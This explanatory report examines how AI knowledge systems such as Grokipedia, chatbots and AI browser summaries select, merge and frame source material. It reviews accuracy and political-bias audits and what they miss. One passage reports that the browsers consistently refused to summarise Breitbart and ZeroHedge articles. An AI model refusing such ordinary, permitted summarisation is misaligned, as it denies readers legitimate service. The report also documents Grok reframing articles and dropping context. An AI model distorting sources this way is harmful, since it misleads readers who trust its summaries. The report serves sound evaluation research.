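# Evaluating AI systems that present reference knowledge: selection, consolidation and framing

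## What happens between a reference source and an AI-written answer?

A generative knowledge system uses a language model to write answers or articles from existing material, instead of showing readers the material itself. Examples include the AI summary at the top of a Google results page, a chatbot that searches the web before it replies, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. The material a system draws on is called its reference corpus, which might be Wikipedia, a set of web pages, or the archive of a forum.

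Wikipedia supplies a good deal of what these systems write. The search-marketing firm Ahrefs ran 13.6 million prompts through ChatGPT and found the English Wikipedia in 2.9 million of the responses, roughly one in five, according to beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, a repost of a report by The Verge. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*, notes that the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, has warned that human visits are declining and links this to AI search summaries and ChatGPT. Presumably many of the readers who no longer visit still get Wikipedia's content, but in wording that its editors did not write and cannot change.

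People who check these systems mostly use accuracy audits and bias audits. An accuracy audit checks whether the statements in a text are true, or at least supported by the cited sources. A bias audit checks whether the text or its sources favour one political side. Neither directly examines what the system took from its corpus, what it left out, or how it changed the material it used.

### From question to answer

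Suppose someone types "What happened at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021?" into a chatbot with web search. The system first turns the question into one or more search queries, and an index returns a ranked list of pages. A page that the index lacks, or ranks fortieth, is unlikely to be used in the answer.

Next, software typically cuts the top pages into passages, scores each passage against the question and puts the best matches into the model's input. The model then uses only some of these passages.

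The model then rewrites the passages, producing new text a word or part of a word at a time. Each choice depends on the question, the passages and patterns from the model's training. The training data usually includes Wikipedia too, so a claim can reach the answer even if the search never found it. Gildersleve suspects that Grok, the xAI model behind Grokipedia, was trained on Wikipedia before it began to rewrite it.

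Last, the interface shows one text, normally with some links. It leaves out the pages that ranked too low to be used, and it shows a contradiction between two passages only if the model included it in the answer.

Grokipedia goes through much the same stages, but Grok wrote or copied the articles in advance, so everyone who opens a page gets the same stored text. This makes Grokipedia much easier to study than a chatbot, whose answer can change from hour to hour or with the phrasing of the question. Outsiders can't observe the intermediate stages in either case, so researchers infer what happened by comparing the corpus with the finished text.

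Material can change in three ways between the source and the answer. The first is selection, the choice of which pages, sources, claims or voices enter the generated text. For example, an answer about 6 January might use a page on police failures and nothing from the pages on the later trials. Selection happens at more than one stage, because a model that condenses ten passages into a paragraph also drops most of their claims.

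Consolidation means rewriting several accounts, which may conflict, into one text. If one source describes an event as an attempted coup and another describes it as a protest that got out of hand, the AI might write only that "unrest" took place, and the reader would not learn that the sources disagreed.

Evaluative framing is wording or emphasis that praises, blames or stresses conflict, whether or not the stated facts are true. For example, "Officers failed to hold the building" and "a crowd overran the officers" can describe the same event.

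The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok*, an essay from a publication that follows Wikipedia, compares Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on the events of January 6, 2021. Wikipedia's title calls the events an attack, and its text describes an attempted self-coup by Donald Trump and an insurrection by his supporters. Grokipedia tends to use "riot" and "incursion", emphasizes security lapses and intelligence failures, and notes that sedition cases were few and many charges were misdemeanors. Yet the essay quotes the commentator Jeremiah Johnson, who found that "nothing in the opening paragraphs is factually incorrect" in Grokipedia's article. If Johnson is right, those paragraphs would pass an accuracy audit. A writer with a low opinion of Grokipedia picked this one page, so the comparison doesn't show how often such differences occur.

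### How Wikipedia exposes disagreement

Wikipedia's volunteers also select, merge and frame material, but they do so in public and under written rules. A reader who distrusts a sentence has several places to check it.

Wikipedia articles use footnotes to tie claims to published sources. Each article also has an edit history, which keeps the successive versions with the time of each change and the account that made it. Gildersleve counted 185 updates to Wikipedia's article on Donald Trump in the three weeks after Grokipedia's launch. Anyone can inspect these updates, although only the most experienced editors may change that page, because of vandalism. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year.

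When one editor undoes another's change, the article's history records a revert. Researchers count reverts as a sign of dispute because a run of them often means that editors are fighting over a passage. This measure is rough, since editors also revert vandalism. Editors use the article's public talk page to argue about whether a sentence should stay, go or change.

The neutral point of view policy governs all of this. It requires editors to represent fairly and proportionately all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic. It was written for human editors, but it contains a rule for each of the three effects.

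Wikipedia's rule for selection is due weight, which means that a view gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among editors or the public. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, offered a rule of thumb in 2003. If a majority holds a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, an editor should easily be able to name prominent adherents. If hardly anyone holds it, it belongs at most in a side article, even if it is true. The article on the Earth therefore does not discuss modern belief in a flat Earth. Besides giving a view too much space, an editor can give it too much weight through detail, placement near the top, the choice of pictures or setting two statements next to each other.

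For consolidation, the policy forbids editors from stating a seriously contested claim as fact. Where reliable sources conflict, editors should attribute each position to those who hold it. Where the sources are about equally prominent, editors should describe both sides, preferably relying on a third source that describes the disagreement impartially. Presenting a fringe theory and a scientific consensus as equals is also a fault, because it creates a false balance.

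On framing, the policy calls for an impartial tone and discourages flattering or disparaging expressions. It also notes that an editor can make an entirely factual article take sides by how they select and arrange the facts, which is very close to the worry about AI-written answers.

The policy is still developing. In June 2026, The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, published a proposed baseline standard for all language editions, after a working group had heard from younger and smaller Wikipedias. The draft is short and simply worded so that volunteers can translate it easily.

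None of this makes Wikipedia neutral. The Wikipedian concedes that the editors with the most time often get their way, that newcomers face a confusing set of policies and customs, and that the site's selectivity about sources is its weakest point. The due weight rule takes its proportions from the sources Wikipedia lists as reliable, so it will not much reassure a reader who thinks that list is slanted. Wikipedia is a convenient baseline because its workings are visible, but when an AI-written text departs from it, someone still has to show which is better.

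### The systems

Grokipedia went online on 27 October 2025 with roughly 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 its landing page listed over six million, according to DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026). The English Wikipedia had about 7.1 million at Grokipedia's launch. Some of Grokipedia's first articles copied Wikipedia's text, with a notice saying so, and Grok had rewritten others. The American fact-checking outlet PolitiFact quotes a podcast description of the plan, which was to research publicly available internet sources, correct Wikipedia's mistakes and "add a lot more context". When PolitiFact reviewed articles, it found that passages which differed from Wikipedia lacked supporting citations, gave no references or introduced misleading or opinionated claims, and that context had often been removed. Readers cannot edit the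 articles, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. This process stopped in late April 2026 and had restarted by the end of September, according to a report by CHIP Online in Turkey, *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

Google AI Overviews are AI-generated summaries that appear above the ordinary links for many searches. Google began showing them to the general public in the United States in May 2024. They draw on web pages in Google's index and link to some of those pages, but a reader can get the answer without opening any of them.

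Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity can search the web during a conversation and cite pages in their replies. The user's wording and earlier messages affect the search, so two people with the same question may get answers from different sources.

The discussion site Reddit introduced Reddit Answers in December 2024. The tool summarises users' posts and links to their threads. Its source is a forum archive, which has no article to use as a baseline, and Reddit has no site-wide neutrality policy. Selection here is largely a matter of whose comments the summary includes.

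These systems also draw on one another. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 Ahrefs analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and in Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search. Wikipedia had about 25 million. Even so, a Wikipedia article can now be selected and rewritten twice, first for Grokipedia and then for a chatbot's reply.

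### The study behind the proposal

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias to study how encyclopedic content changes when a generative system assembles and presents material that people have already written. The group, at Sapienza University of Rome, found that Grokipedia took and rewrote some kinds of Wikipedia page much more often than others. The network of who acts on whom in the articles stayed largely the same, and framing shifted only for a subset of pages. The paper, which appeared in February, concludes that evaluations of such systems based only on accuracy or ideological bias are "insufficient to capture their full impact". It proposes examining three more things: selection from the reference corpus, the consolidation of contested material through rewriting, and shifts in evaluative framing.

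The researchers copied Grokipedia between 29 October and 2 November 2025, within a week of its launch. The site listed 876,250 page addresses. The researchers downloaded 874,955 pages and discarded the about 5 percent that contained only a message that the page did not exist yet. They also collected 13,116 edits that 4,506 users had proposed by 24 November.

The Wikipedia page views were from January 2025, and the reference counts came from a copy of the whole English edition dated 20 November. The Wikipedia edits and reverts covered 27 October to 24 November, to match the Grokipedia edits.

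For the closer reading of the texts, Hadad and colleagues started with the 5,000 English Wikipedia pages that had the most views in the 60 days before 29 November and kept those that Grokipedia also had. Language models sorted these by topic and proposed 440 pages on US politics, 374 on geopolitics and 382 on conspiracy theories. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 185, 150 and 60 respectively. The results on framing therefore concern heavily read pages on contentious subjects, and provide little evidence about articles on subjects like beetles or railway stations, which make up most of an encyclopedia.

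The researchers fetched the Wikipedia articles for this part after they had drawn up the list of 29 November, about four weeks after they copied Grokipedia. Unless they used older versions of the articles, which they do not mention doing, some of the differences may also just reflect events in November. If a politician resigned or got into a scandal that month, the Wikipedia article would have changed after the Grokipedia one was copied.

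Hadad and colleagues state that they did not evaluate factual accuracy, persuasive effects or ideological intent, which limits what they can claim against the older tests. Because they did not audit the same pages for accuracy, they cannot point to an article that passes such an audit and still distorts its source. They also did not show the texts to readers. They documented differences between two encyclopedias, but their argument that the older tests are "insufficient" needs support from other evidence.

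The snapshot also dates from version 0.1. DiResta and Robertson found signs of a mass rewrite of Grokipedia on 14 March 2026, and version 0.3 followed at the end of September, so the pages may have changed since Hadad and colleagues measured them.

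## What do accuracy and political bias audits measure, and what can they miss?

Hadad and colleagues did not audit their own pages for accuracy or political bias, so the argument that such audits are insufficient is based on how the audits work and what other researchers have found with them.

### How an accuracy audit works

An auditor splits a text into separate claims, checks each claim against a source, and reports the share of claims that the source supports. People used to do this by hand, but now an LLM judge, a language model that labels texts in place of human raters, usually does most of it.

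In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check summaries of news articles. The model first rewrote each summary as a list of sentences that make sense on their own, replacing a word like "he" with the person's name. The researchers told it to keep any attribution ("the governor said") and any words that mark a statement as uncertain, such as "may" or "perhaps".

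The model then compared each sentence with the original article and gave it one of three labels. "Supported" means that the article backs every fact in the sentence. "Contradicted" means that the article conflicts with at least one of them. "Unverifiable" means that the article neither confirms nor rules out at least one. The score is then:

accuracy = supported sentences ÷ all sentences checked

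A summary with eight supported sentences, one contradicted and one unverifiable would score 80 percent. One wrong detail fails a whole sentence. Human annotators also labelled 880 of the sentences, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs 94 percent of the time. Two annotators separately labelled 269 of these and agreed on 87 percent.

This kind of audit tests whether a summary matches its source, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. A summary that faithfully repeated an article's mistakes would get full marks. One article gave the wrong title for a book by Anthony Fauci, the former US health official. The summary gave the right title, so the annotator had to mark the sentence as contradicted. Another summary correctly explained that the Sensex and the Nifty are Indian share indexes, but the sentence counted as unverifiable because the article hadn't mentioned this.

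The formula also counts only the sentences that the system wrote. If a browser reduced a 2,000-word article to one correct sentence, the summary would score 100 percent. Statisticians call this kind of measure precision, the share of what is present that is right. Recall is the share of what should be present that is present. Coverage, or how much of the content of a source or of one side of a dispute appears in the generated text, is a form of recall, so a precision score does not measure it.

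### Three kinds of bias audit

Bias audits differ much more from one another, because people disagree about what political bias is. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that there is no agreed definition and that other measures might give quite different results.

One way to measure political bias is to score the sources an article cites. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, took the 20,000 most-edited pages of the English Wikipedia and found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia in November 2025. For each article, they averaged the left-right scores of the news outlets it cited, using public datasets. They then subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's, so a positive result meant that Grokipedia relied on outlets further to the right.

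They also measured how similar the two texts were. The pairs fell into two groups, with 34 percent closely alike and 66 percent clearly different. The political leaning of the sources barely changed in the similar pairs. In the others it shifted to the right on average, although many individual articles shifted left. The rightward shift was strongest in religion, history, and literature and art. Politics was not among the subjects with the strongest shift, although its texts were among those that differed most.

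Even the rewritten Grokipedia articles drew mostly on left-leaning outlets. The press release for this research, Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), accurately reports both the shift and the overall similarity, but it puts the shift in the headline and the similarity further down the page.

The outlet scores come from data on audiences' social media activity and mainly cover widely shared news sites, so an academic book or a government report usually isn't counted. A football report in a left-leaning newspaper counts as a left-leaning source. If Grok rewrote every sentence of an article but kept every footnote, the measured shift would be zero. An earlier version of the research, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), states that selective omissions and subtle rhetorical shifts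 were outside the scope of its automated comparison.

Other researchers score the wording itself. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used Political DEBATE, a language model trained to classify political text. For every sentence in a biography, it estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives, and separately the probability that the author supports liberals. The researchers averaged these over the whole text:

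lean = average probability of "supports conservatives" − average probability of "supports liberals"

The lean shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's. One example concerns Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who in April 2019 signed a law that bans abortion once a doctor can detect a heartbeat. Wikipedia reports the signing plainly, and the classifier put the probability of a conservative author at 0.000005. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the probability rose to 0.9999996. Few people would dispute that DeWine opposes abortion, so an accuracy audit would presumably pass both sentences.

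AI developers also test their own chatbots for political bias. Anthropic's test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching the same subject from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, mainly on whether the two were equally helpful, so a model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much, and the choice of grader matters somewhat. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when used as the grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. These models are now old, but Anthropic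 still uses the test routinely, and a 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a new model, has a separate section on political even-handedness.

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics. The five range in phrasing from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. GPT-5 graded each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of fault, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or amplifying the user's anger. OpenAI found little bias in replies to neutral questions and moderate bias in replies to angry ones, with more bias when the angry question was liberal. It estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias, partly because few people ask slanted political questions.

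### An example with a dam

Suppose a corpus holds ten facts about a dam. Five are about its power output, such as its capacity and the number of homes it supplies. The other five are about the people it displaced, such as how many lost their homes and what compensation they received. Two systems answer the request "Tell me about the dam". Each uses six of the facts and reports them all correctly.

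| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts on power output | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Facts on displaced people | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Facts used in total | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Statements the corpus supports | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Left-right score | 0 | 0 |

Both answers are fully accurate, and both score zero on a left-right scale, assuming neither party has made the dam its cause. If all ten facts came from the same newspaper, the cited outlets would also have the same slant. Yet coverage of the displacement is 3/5 in one answer and 1/5 in the other, and someone who read only Answer B would come away with a rather different idea of the dam than someone who read only Answer A.

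A simple test of completeness would also give the answers the same score, because each includes six facts out of ten. To detect the difference, the auditor has to sort the facts by subject or side and calculate coverage for each group.

Answer B would be the better answer if the user had asked how much electricity the dam produces. The even split in the corpus depends on who happened to write about the dam, so it isn't a standard of fairness. Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, an editor would ask how prominent each subject is in reliable sources. Coverage figures can show that two answers differ, but someone still has to decide what a good answer would contain.

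The example is also invented, so it shows that a text can pass both audits and still leave out most of one side, but not how often this happens.

### Averages that cancel out

Even an audit that measures something relevant can produce a figure near zero if it averages over the wrong group. Koch and Posztos compared 98,013 biographies that they found on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia in February 2026. The average shift in political lean was 0.002. An auditor who saw only this average could easily have concluded that Grokipedia's biographies are no more conservative than Wikipedia's.

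Most of these people are not American politicians, and there is little reason to expect a medieval composer's biography, for example, to lean left or right. For the 572 Republican politicians in the set, the average shift was 0.126, and 89 percent of their biographies moved to the right. For the 590 Democrats, the average shift was 0.001, and 53 percent moved to the right.

The Democrats' biographies also changed, although this result looks like favouritism towards Republicans alone. In the Democrats' biographies, the average probability that the author supports conservatives rose by 0.044 and the average probability that the author supports liberals rose by 0.043. The researchers subtracted one from the other, so the two increases almost cancelled out. In the Republicans' biographies, the probability that the author supports conservatives rose by 0.129, while the probability that the author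 supports liberals rose by only 0.002.

Koch and Posztos then compared lean with each politician's ideology. They took this from DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress, with negative numbers for liberals and positive ones for conservatives. In November 2026, for the 1,022 politicians who had a score, lean rose by 0.437 per unit of ideology on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia. The difference between the two encyclopedias comes to roughly:

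lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

For a Republican with an ideology score of 0.5, this gives a shift of about 0.18 to the right. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3. Democrats to the left of that point tend to get biographies that read as more liberal than Wikipedia's, while those nearer the centre tend to get more conservative ones. The Democratic average is presumably so close to zero because these shifts offset each other. The researchers interpret this as Grokipedia stretching the political spectrum instead of favouring one party.

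The pattern held in several checks. Grokipedia's slope was about twice Wikipedia's within each party and among the pairs of articles closest in length. The party averages in November, after the apparent rewrite of March 2026, were almost the same as in February. Phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress, counted separately and without a language model, also increased in the Republican biographies but not in the Democratic ones.

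Koch and Posztos also checked whether Musk's political allies got special treatment. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's America PAC, a campaign spending group, had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172. For 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money, the shift was 0.156. There is no sign of strong favouritism, but the groups are too small to rule out a modest amount.

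Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't separate taking a politician's side from describing that politician's positions, so it is less clear what these numbers mean. Wikipedia's own slope is 0.210, which means that its biography of a very conservative senator scores as more conservative than its biography of a moderate one, probably because it describes more conservative positions. If Grokipedia spent more sentences on what politicians believe, its slope would rise even if Grok never praised anyone, and that would be an effect of selection. A rise caused by approving adjectives would be an effect of evaluative framing. Koch and Posztos think the DeWine sentence points to framing, but say that only annotating individual sentences could settle the question.

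### Accuracy, bias and emotion in the same summaries

Xia and colleagues applied all three kinds of measure to the same texts, so their study is the most useful for judging what a third measure adds. They started with 15,000 political news articles published between January 2024 and June 2025, 1,000 from each of 15 American outlets. Five of the outlets lean left, five are centrist and five lean right. In February and March 2026, the researchers' software opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and asked each browser's built-in tool for a summary, as an ordinary user might. Chrome uses Gemini, and Edge uses Copilot. All three browsers produced usable summaries for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331.

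The researchers also considered Breitbart and ZeroHedge but left both out because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. The averages therefore don't include these refusals, which probably matter more to readers of those sites than any change of tone.

The source article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in an average summary, contradicted 2.5 percent and left 14.7 percent unverifiable. Among the browsers, Edge had the highest share of supported sentences at 88.3 percent, followed by Comet at 83.4 percent and Chrome at 76.6 percent. Most summaries from each browser had at least one fault. Although Edge had the best average, Comet had the most faultless summaries, at 42.1 percent, compared with 25.3 percent for Edge and 12.1 percent for Chrome. Accuracy hardly varied with the politics of the outlet, and by topic it ranged only from 80.7 percent for guns to 85.7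 percent for courts.

An annotator found 163 faulty sentences in 90 summaries. Most of the errors were small, and only nine of the sentences contained a made-up claim.

GPT-5.2 rated the political bias of every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. Summaries were less biased than the original for 28.3 percent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of right-leaning ones, while 94.7 percent of neutral articles got neutral summaries. These averages don't show that Edge toned down 53 percent of right-leaning articles but only 34 percent of left-leaning ones, a gap that Chrome and Comet did not have.

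The summaries also treated the parties differently. When an article was favourable to Republicans, 41.2 percent of the summaries were more neutral than the article, compared with 22.6 percent when it was hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 34.9 and 33.3 percent. After reading a sample of 60 summaries, the researchers attributed at least part of this difference to the articles. Praise often took the form of positive framing or one-sided quotation, which summaries easily lose, while criticism was often what the article was about. The researchers were more suspicious of Edge, which usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise" summary but sometimes wrote "neutral" instead of "concise". It did so for 6.6 percent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of pro-Democratic ones.

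The researchers also used software to rate the articles and summaries for negative language, anger and fear. The table shows how often a summary weakened one of these qualities when the article had it, and how often it introduced one that the article lacked, averaged over the three browsers.

| Quality | Weakened, where the article had it | Introduced, where the article lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right bias | about 31% | about 5% |
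| Negative language | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The summaries were mostly calmer than the news. They were also usually clearer and contained less clickbait and fewer personal opinions, though 78 percent of the most engaging articles became less engaging. Calm is not an improvement for every article. Xia and colleagues point out that journalists can use tone to show readers how urgent or important something is, and that a summary loses this information when it flattens the tone. An audit of only accuracy and partisan bias would have recorded that partisan language was flattened, but not that anger or urgency was lost.

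Fear was the exception to the summaries' generally calm tone. When an article contained no fear, Chrome's summary added it 15 percent of the time and Comet's 14 percent, compared with 6 percent for Edge's. These figures are rough because GPT-5.2's fear ratings matched a human annotator's only 74 percent of the time, the lowest agreement for any quality in the study. That check also covered only 25 articles and their 75 summaries.

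The researchers read 70 articles without fear whose three summaries had all scored as more fearful, and 159 neutral articles whose three summaries had all scored as more negative, to find out why. Usually it was because the summaries had condensed long arguments into blunt claims and dropped the hedging and context. For example, a 20-paragraph article from the news channel MSNBC on the proposed "DOGE dividend checks" quoted both sides and included detailed calculations, but the summaries opened by stating that the checks were almost certainly not going to happen. Another article reported first that a fire was under control and then how it had started, while the summaries began with the fire breaking out.

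The fire is probably the clearest real example of a change that both older audits would miss, because the article supports every sentence, the topic isn't partisan, and only the order changed. The change is also fairly harmless, and many readers would prefer events in chronological order.

Xia and colleagues conclude that the added fear and negativity came mainly from a skewed presentation of facts in the source, not from invented ones. This is good evidence that a text can become more alarming without becoming false. But they give examples and do not count how many of the more fearful summaries also had high accuracy and no added political bias. They scored every summary on all three measures, so the count would not be hard to make, and it would test far more directly the claim that accuracy and political bias audits are not enough. An accuracy audit would probably catch some of the skewed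 summaries. One said that Trump had not tried to reconcile with Nikki Haley, a rival for the Republican nomination, where the article said he had made few attempts, and the annotator marked it as a contradiction.

### Are the two audits insufficient?

Taken literally, the claim is hard to refute, because almost no pair of tests could capture the full impact of anything. It would be more useful to claim that AI-written texts often pass both audits and still change their source material in important ways. To show this, Hadad and colleagues would have had to run both audits and look for such changes in the pages that passed.

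This filter might well have removed some of their findings. Several of the pages that Grokipedia framed more favourably than Wikipedia did are about Republican politicians, such as Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, and a decent bias audit has a fair chance of noticing that pattern.

The older tests are also sometimes broader than the claim implies. Some accuracy tests score completeness. The tester lists the facts that a good answer should contain and counts how many appear. An ordinary accuracy audit can also catch certain faults of consolidation. The most common error in the browser summaries was wrong attribution, which accounted for 51 of the 163 faulty sentences. Typically, two people had said different things, and the summary attributed both statements to both people. The sentence-by-sentence check found these merging errors.

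Bias tests have moved even further in this direction. One of the five faults OpenAI tests for is "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for a one-sided answer. It was among the three most common forms of bias that OpenAI found. In October 2025, four months before Hadad and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI also stated that a reply can be biased through emphasis or selective evidence "even when individual facts are correct". Anthropic's test measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views, and the four models with the highest rates ranged from 31 to 46 percent. Xia and colleagues' instructions to their judge list missing perspectives as a sign of political bias.

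In a study of the Swedish election of September 2026, the labels depend partly on whether a response mentions opposing arguments. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, such as speeches and policy briefs, on 107 political proposals. Each request came in a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, which produced 148,302 responses in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted these into "only pro", "mostly pro", "neutral/ambivalent", "mostly con", "only con" and refusals. A response is "only pro" if it never mentions an opposing argument, and "mostly pro" if it includes at least one caveat.

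With neutral wording, most of ChatGPT's responses were balanced or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals. Most of Grok's responses were "only pro" on 50 proposals, and most of DeepSeek's were on 38. An average position on a left-right scale would not have revealed these differences. The wording of the requests probably explains part of them, since one of the neutral examples asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a one-sided essay is a reasonable response to that request. Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking Gemini's labels against human ones.

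The researchers then converted the labels into a score from −2 (only con) to +2 (only pro), which again loses the information on missing views. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 responses that were only in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and refused three times. The average is −0.459, which looks like mild opposition, but 31 of the 74 responses, excluding refusals, left out one side entirely. The researchers note that a score near zero can mean that most responses were balanced or that one-sided responses cancelled each other out.

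Bias audits do detect some omissions, but none of these tests compares an answer with the material the system had available. OpenAI excluded web search because it involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources, and the Swedish requests came without a set of documents. The judge therefore has to decide from its own knowledge which perspectives are missing. It can detect that an essay on immigration gives only one side, but it can't detect that the search returned five pages on displaced villagers and the model used one. The developers' prompts and the Swedish proposals also concern politics and contested social questions, so a subject like the dam would probably never come up. The Swedish labels record whether the other side appears at all, so one sentence of caveat at the end of a long essay is enough to change "only pro" to "mostly pro".

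Testing a model in a chat is also a poor substitute for testing what someone publishes with it. Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's evaluation. The month before, a Grok model had filled Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose biographies of politicians turned out to be about twice as sensitive to ideology as Wikipedia's. Anyone who relied on the chat score would not have expected the Grokipedia result. The two results don't contradict each other, though, because the tests measure different things and xAI has not published the instructions behind Grokipedia.

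The claim holds only in a narrower form. An audit that counts supported statements and averages a left-right score can miss uneven coverage, opposite shifts that cancel out, and changes of tone unrelated to party. The dam example shows that the first is possible, and the biographies and browser summaries show that the other two occur. Better accuracy and bias tests already address some of these problems, and more tests could if auditors broke down their results by group and compared each answer with its sources. Nobody has yet shown how often a text that passes the better tests still misrepresents its sources.

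## Which pages does an AI encyclopedia include, and which does it rewrite?

An AI encyclopedia can change its reference corpus just by leaving pages out. At launch, Grokipedia had about 12 percent as many articles as the English Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia's articles at the end of October 2025 and matched them by title to Wikipedia pages. Those Wikipedia pages received over 4.9 billion views that month, roughly 69 percent of the site's total. By these figures, the pages Grokipedia included averaged about 5,500 views each, compared with about 350 for those it left out.

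This fits what Musk said about the project. In the PolitiFact review *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, Tuquero (2025) quotes him as saying that his team had Grok work through Wikipedia's top million articles and "add, modify and delete". "Top" could mean several things, but the view counts suggest that xAI mostly chose articles by readership.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Canada and Australia accounted for 95 percent of the views of the included pages in the month before launch. This may be weak evidence about Grokipedia's selection, because the English Wikipedia as a whole presumably has a similar readership, and the researchers give no figure for the omitted pages.

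Popular pages also tend to have more references, edits and disputes, so view counts alone do not show which factor mattered. Hadad and colleagues tried to separate these factors with two regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while the others stay fixed. The outcome in the first is whether a Wikipedia page has a counterpart on Grokipedia. The second covers only the pages that do, and its outcome is whether Grok rewrote them. Both use four counts for each Wikipedia page: monthly views, references, recent edits and recent reverts.

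### Sorting the pages into levels

All four counts are extremely uneven. Most Wikipedia pages get few views, for example, while a handful get millions, and those few could dominate a regression. Hadad and colleagues therefore replaced each count with one of four levels: Low, Mid, High or Very High.

They set the boundaries by taking the mean again and again. Suppose ten pages have these monthly views:

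5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 80, 300, 700, 800

1. The mean of all ten is 200. The seven pages below it are Low, and they drop out of the list.
2. The mean of the remaining three (300, 700 and 800) is 600. The page with 300 views is Mid and drops out.
3. The mean of the last two is 750. The page with 700 views is High.
4. The page with 800 views is Very High.

The method keeps extreme values from dominating, but it loses a lot of detail among the least-viewed pages. In this example, the pages with 5 and 80 views count as equally popular, while the pages with 700 and 800 views are one level apart. The same happens with the real data. Triedman and Mantzarlis's figures imply that an average Wikipedia article gets about 1,000 views a month, so the Low level probably runs from zero to about that number, and it contains most of the encyclopedia.

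### From levels to probabilities

Both outcomes are yes-or-no, so Hadad and colleagues used logistic regression, which works with log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, in this case about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of zero, and 0.2 gives about −1.39.

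The reason for this detour is that probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1. If a model simply added 0.3 for each step up in popularity, it would soon predict a probability above 1. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add up as many effects as it likes and then convert the total back into a probability. The equation is:

log-odds = a + b₁ × views + b₂ × edits + b₃ × references + b₄ × reverts + b₅ × (edits × reverts)

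Each regression estimates a and b₁ to b₅ from the data. A positive b₁ means that pages with more views are more likely to be on Grokipedia (or, in the second regression, to have a rewritten text) than pages with fewer views and the same values of the other variables. A revert is itself an edit, so the two counts overlap. The last term, an interaction, lets the effect of reverts depend on how much editing there was overall.

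Page views had by far the strongest effect on inclusion. With the other factors fixed, a page with Low views had an estimated probability of 0.005 of being on Grokipedia, compared with 0.83 for a page with Very High views. If the four levels are equally spaced, as the equation implies, each step up multiplies the odds of inclusion by about ten, and the two middle levels have probabilities of roughly 0.05 and 0.33.

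Pages with more reverts were also more likely to be included. References mattered less.

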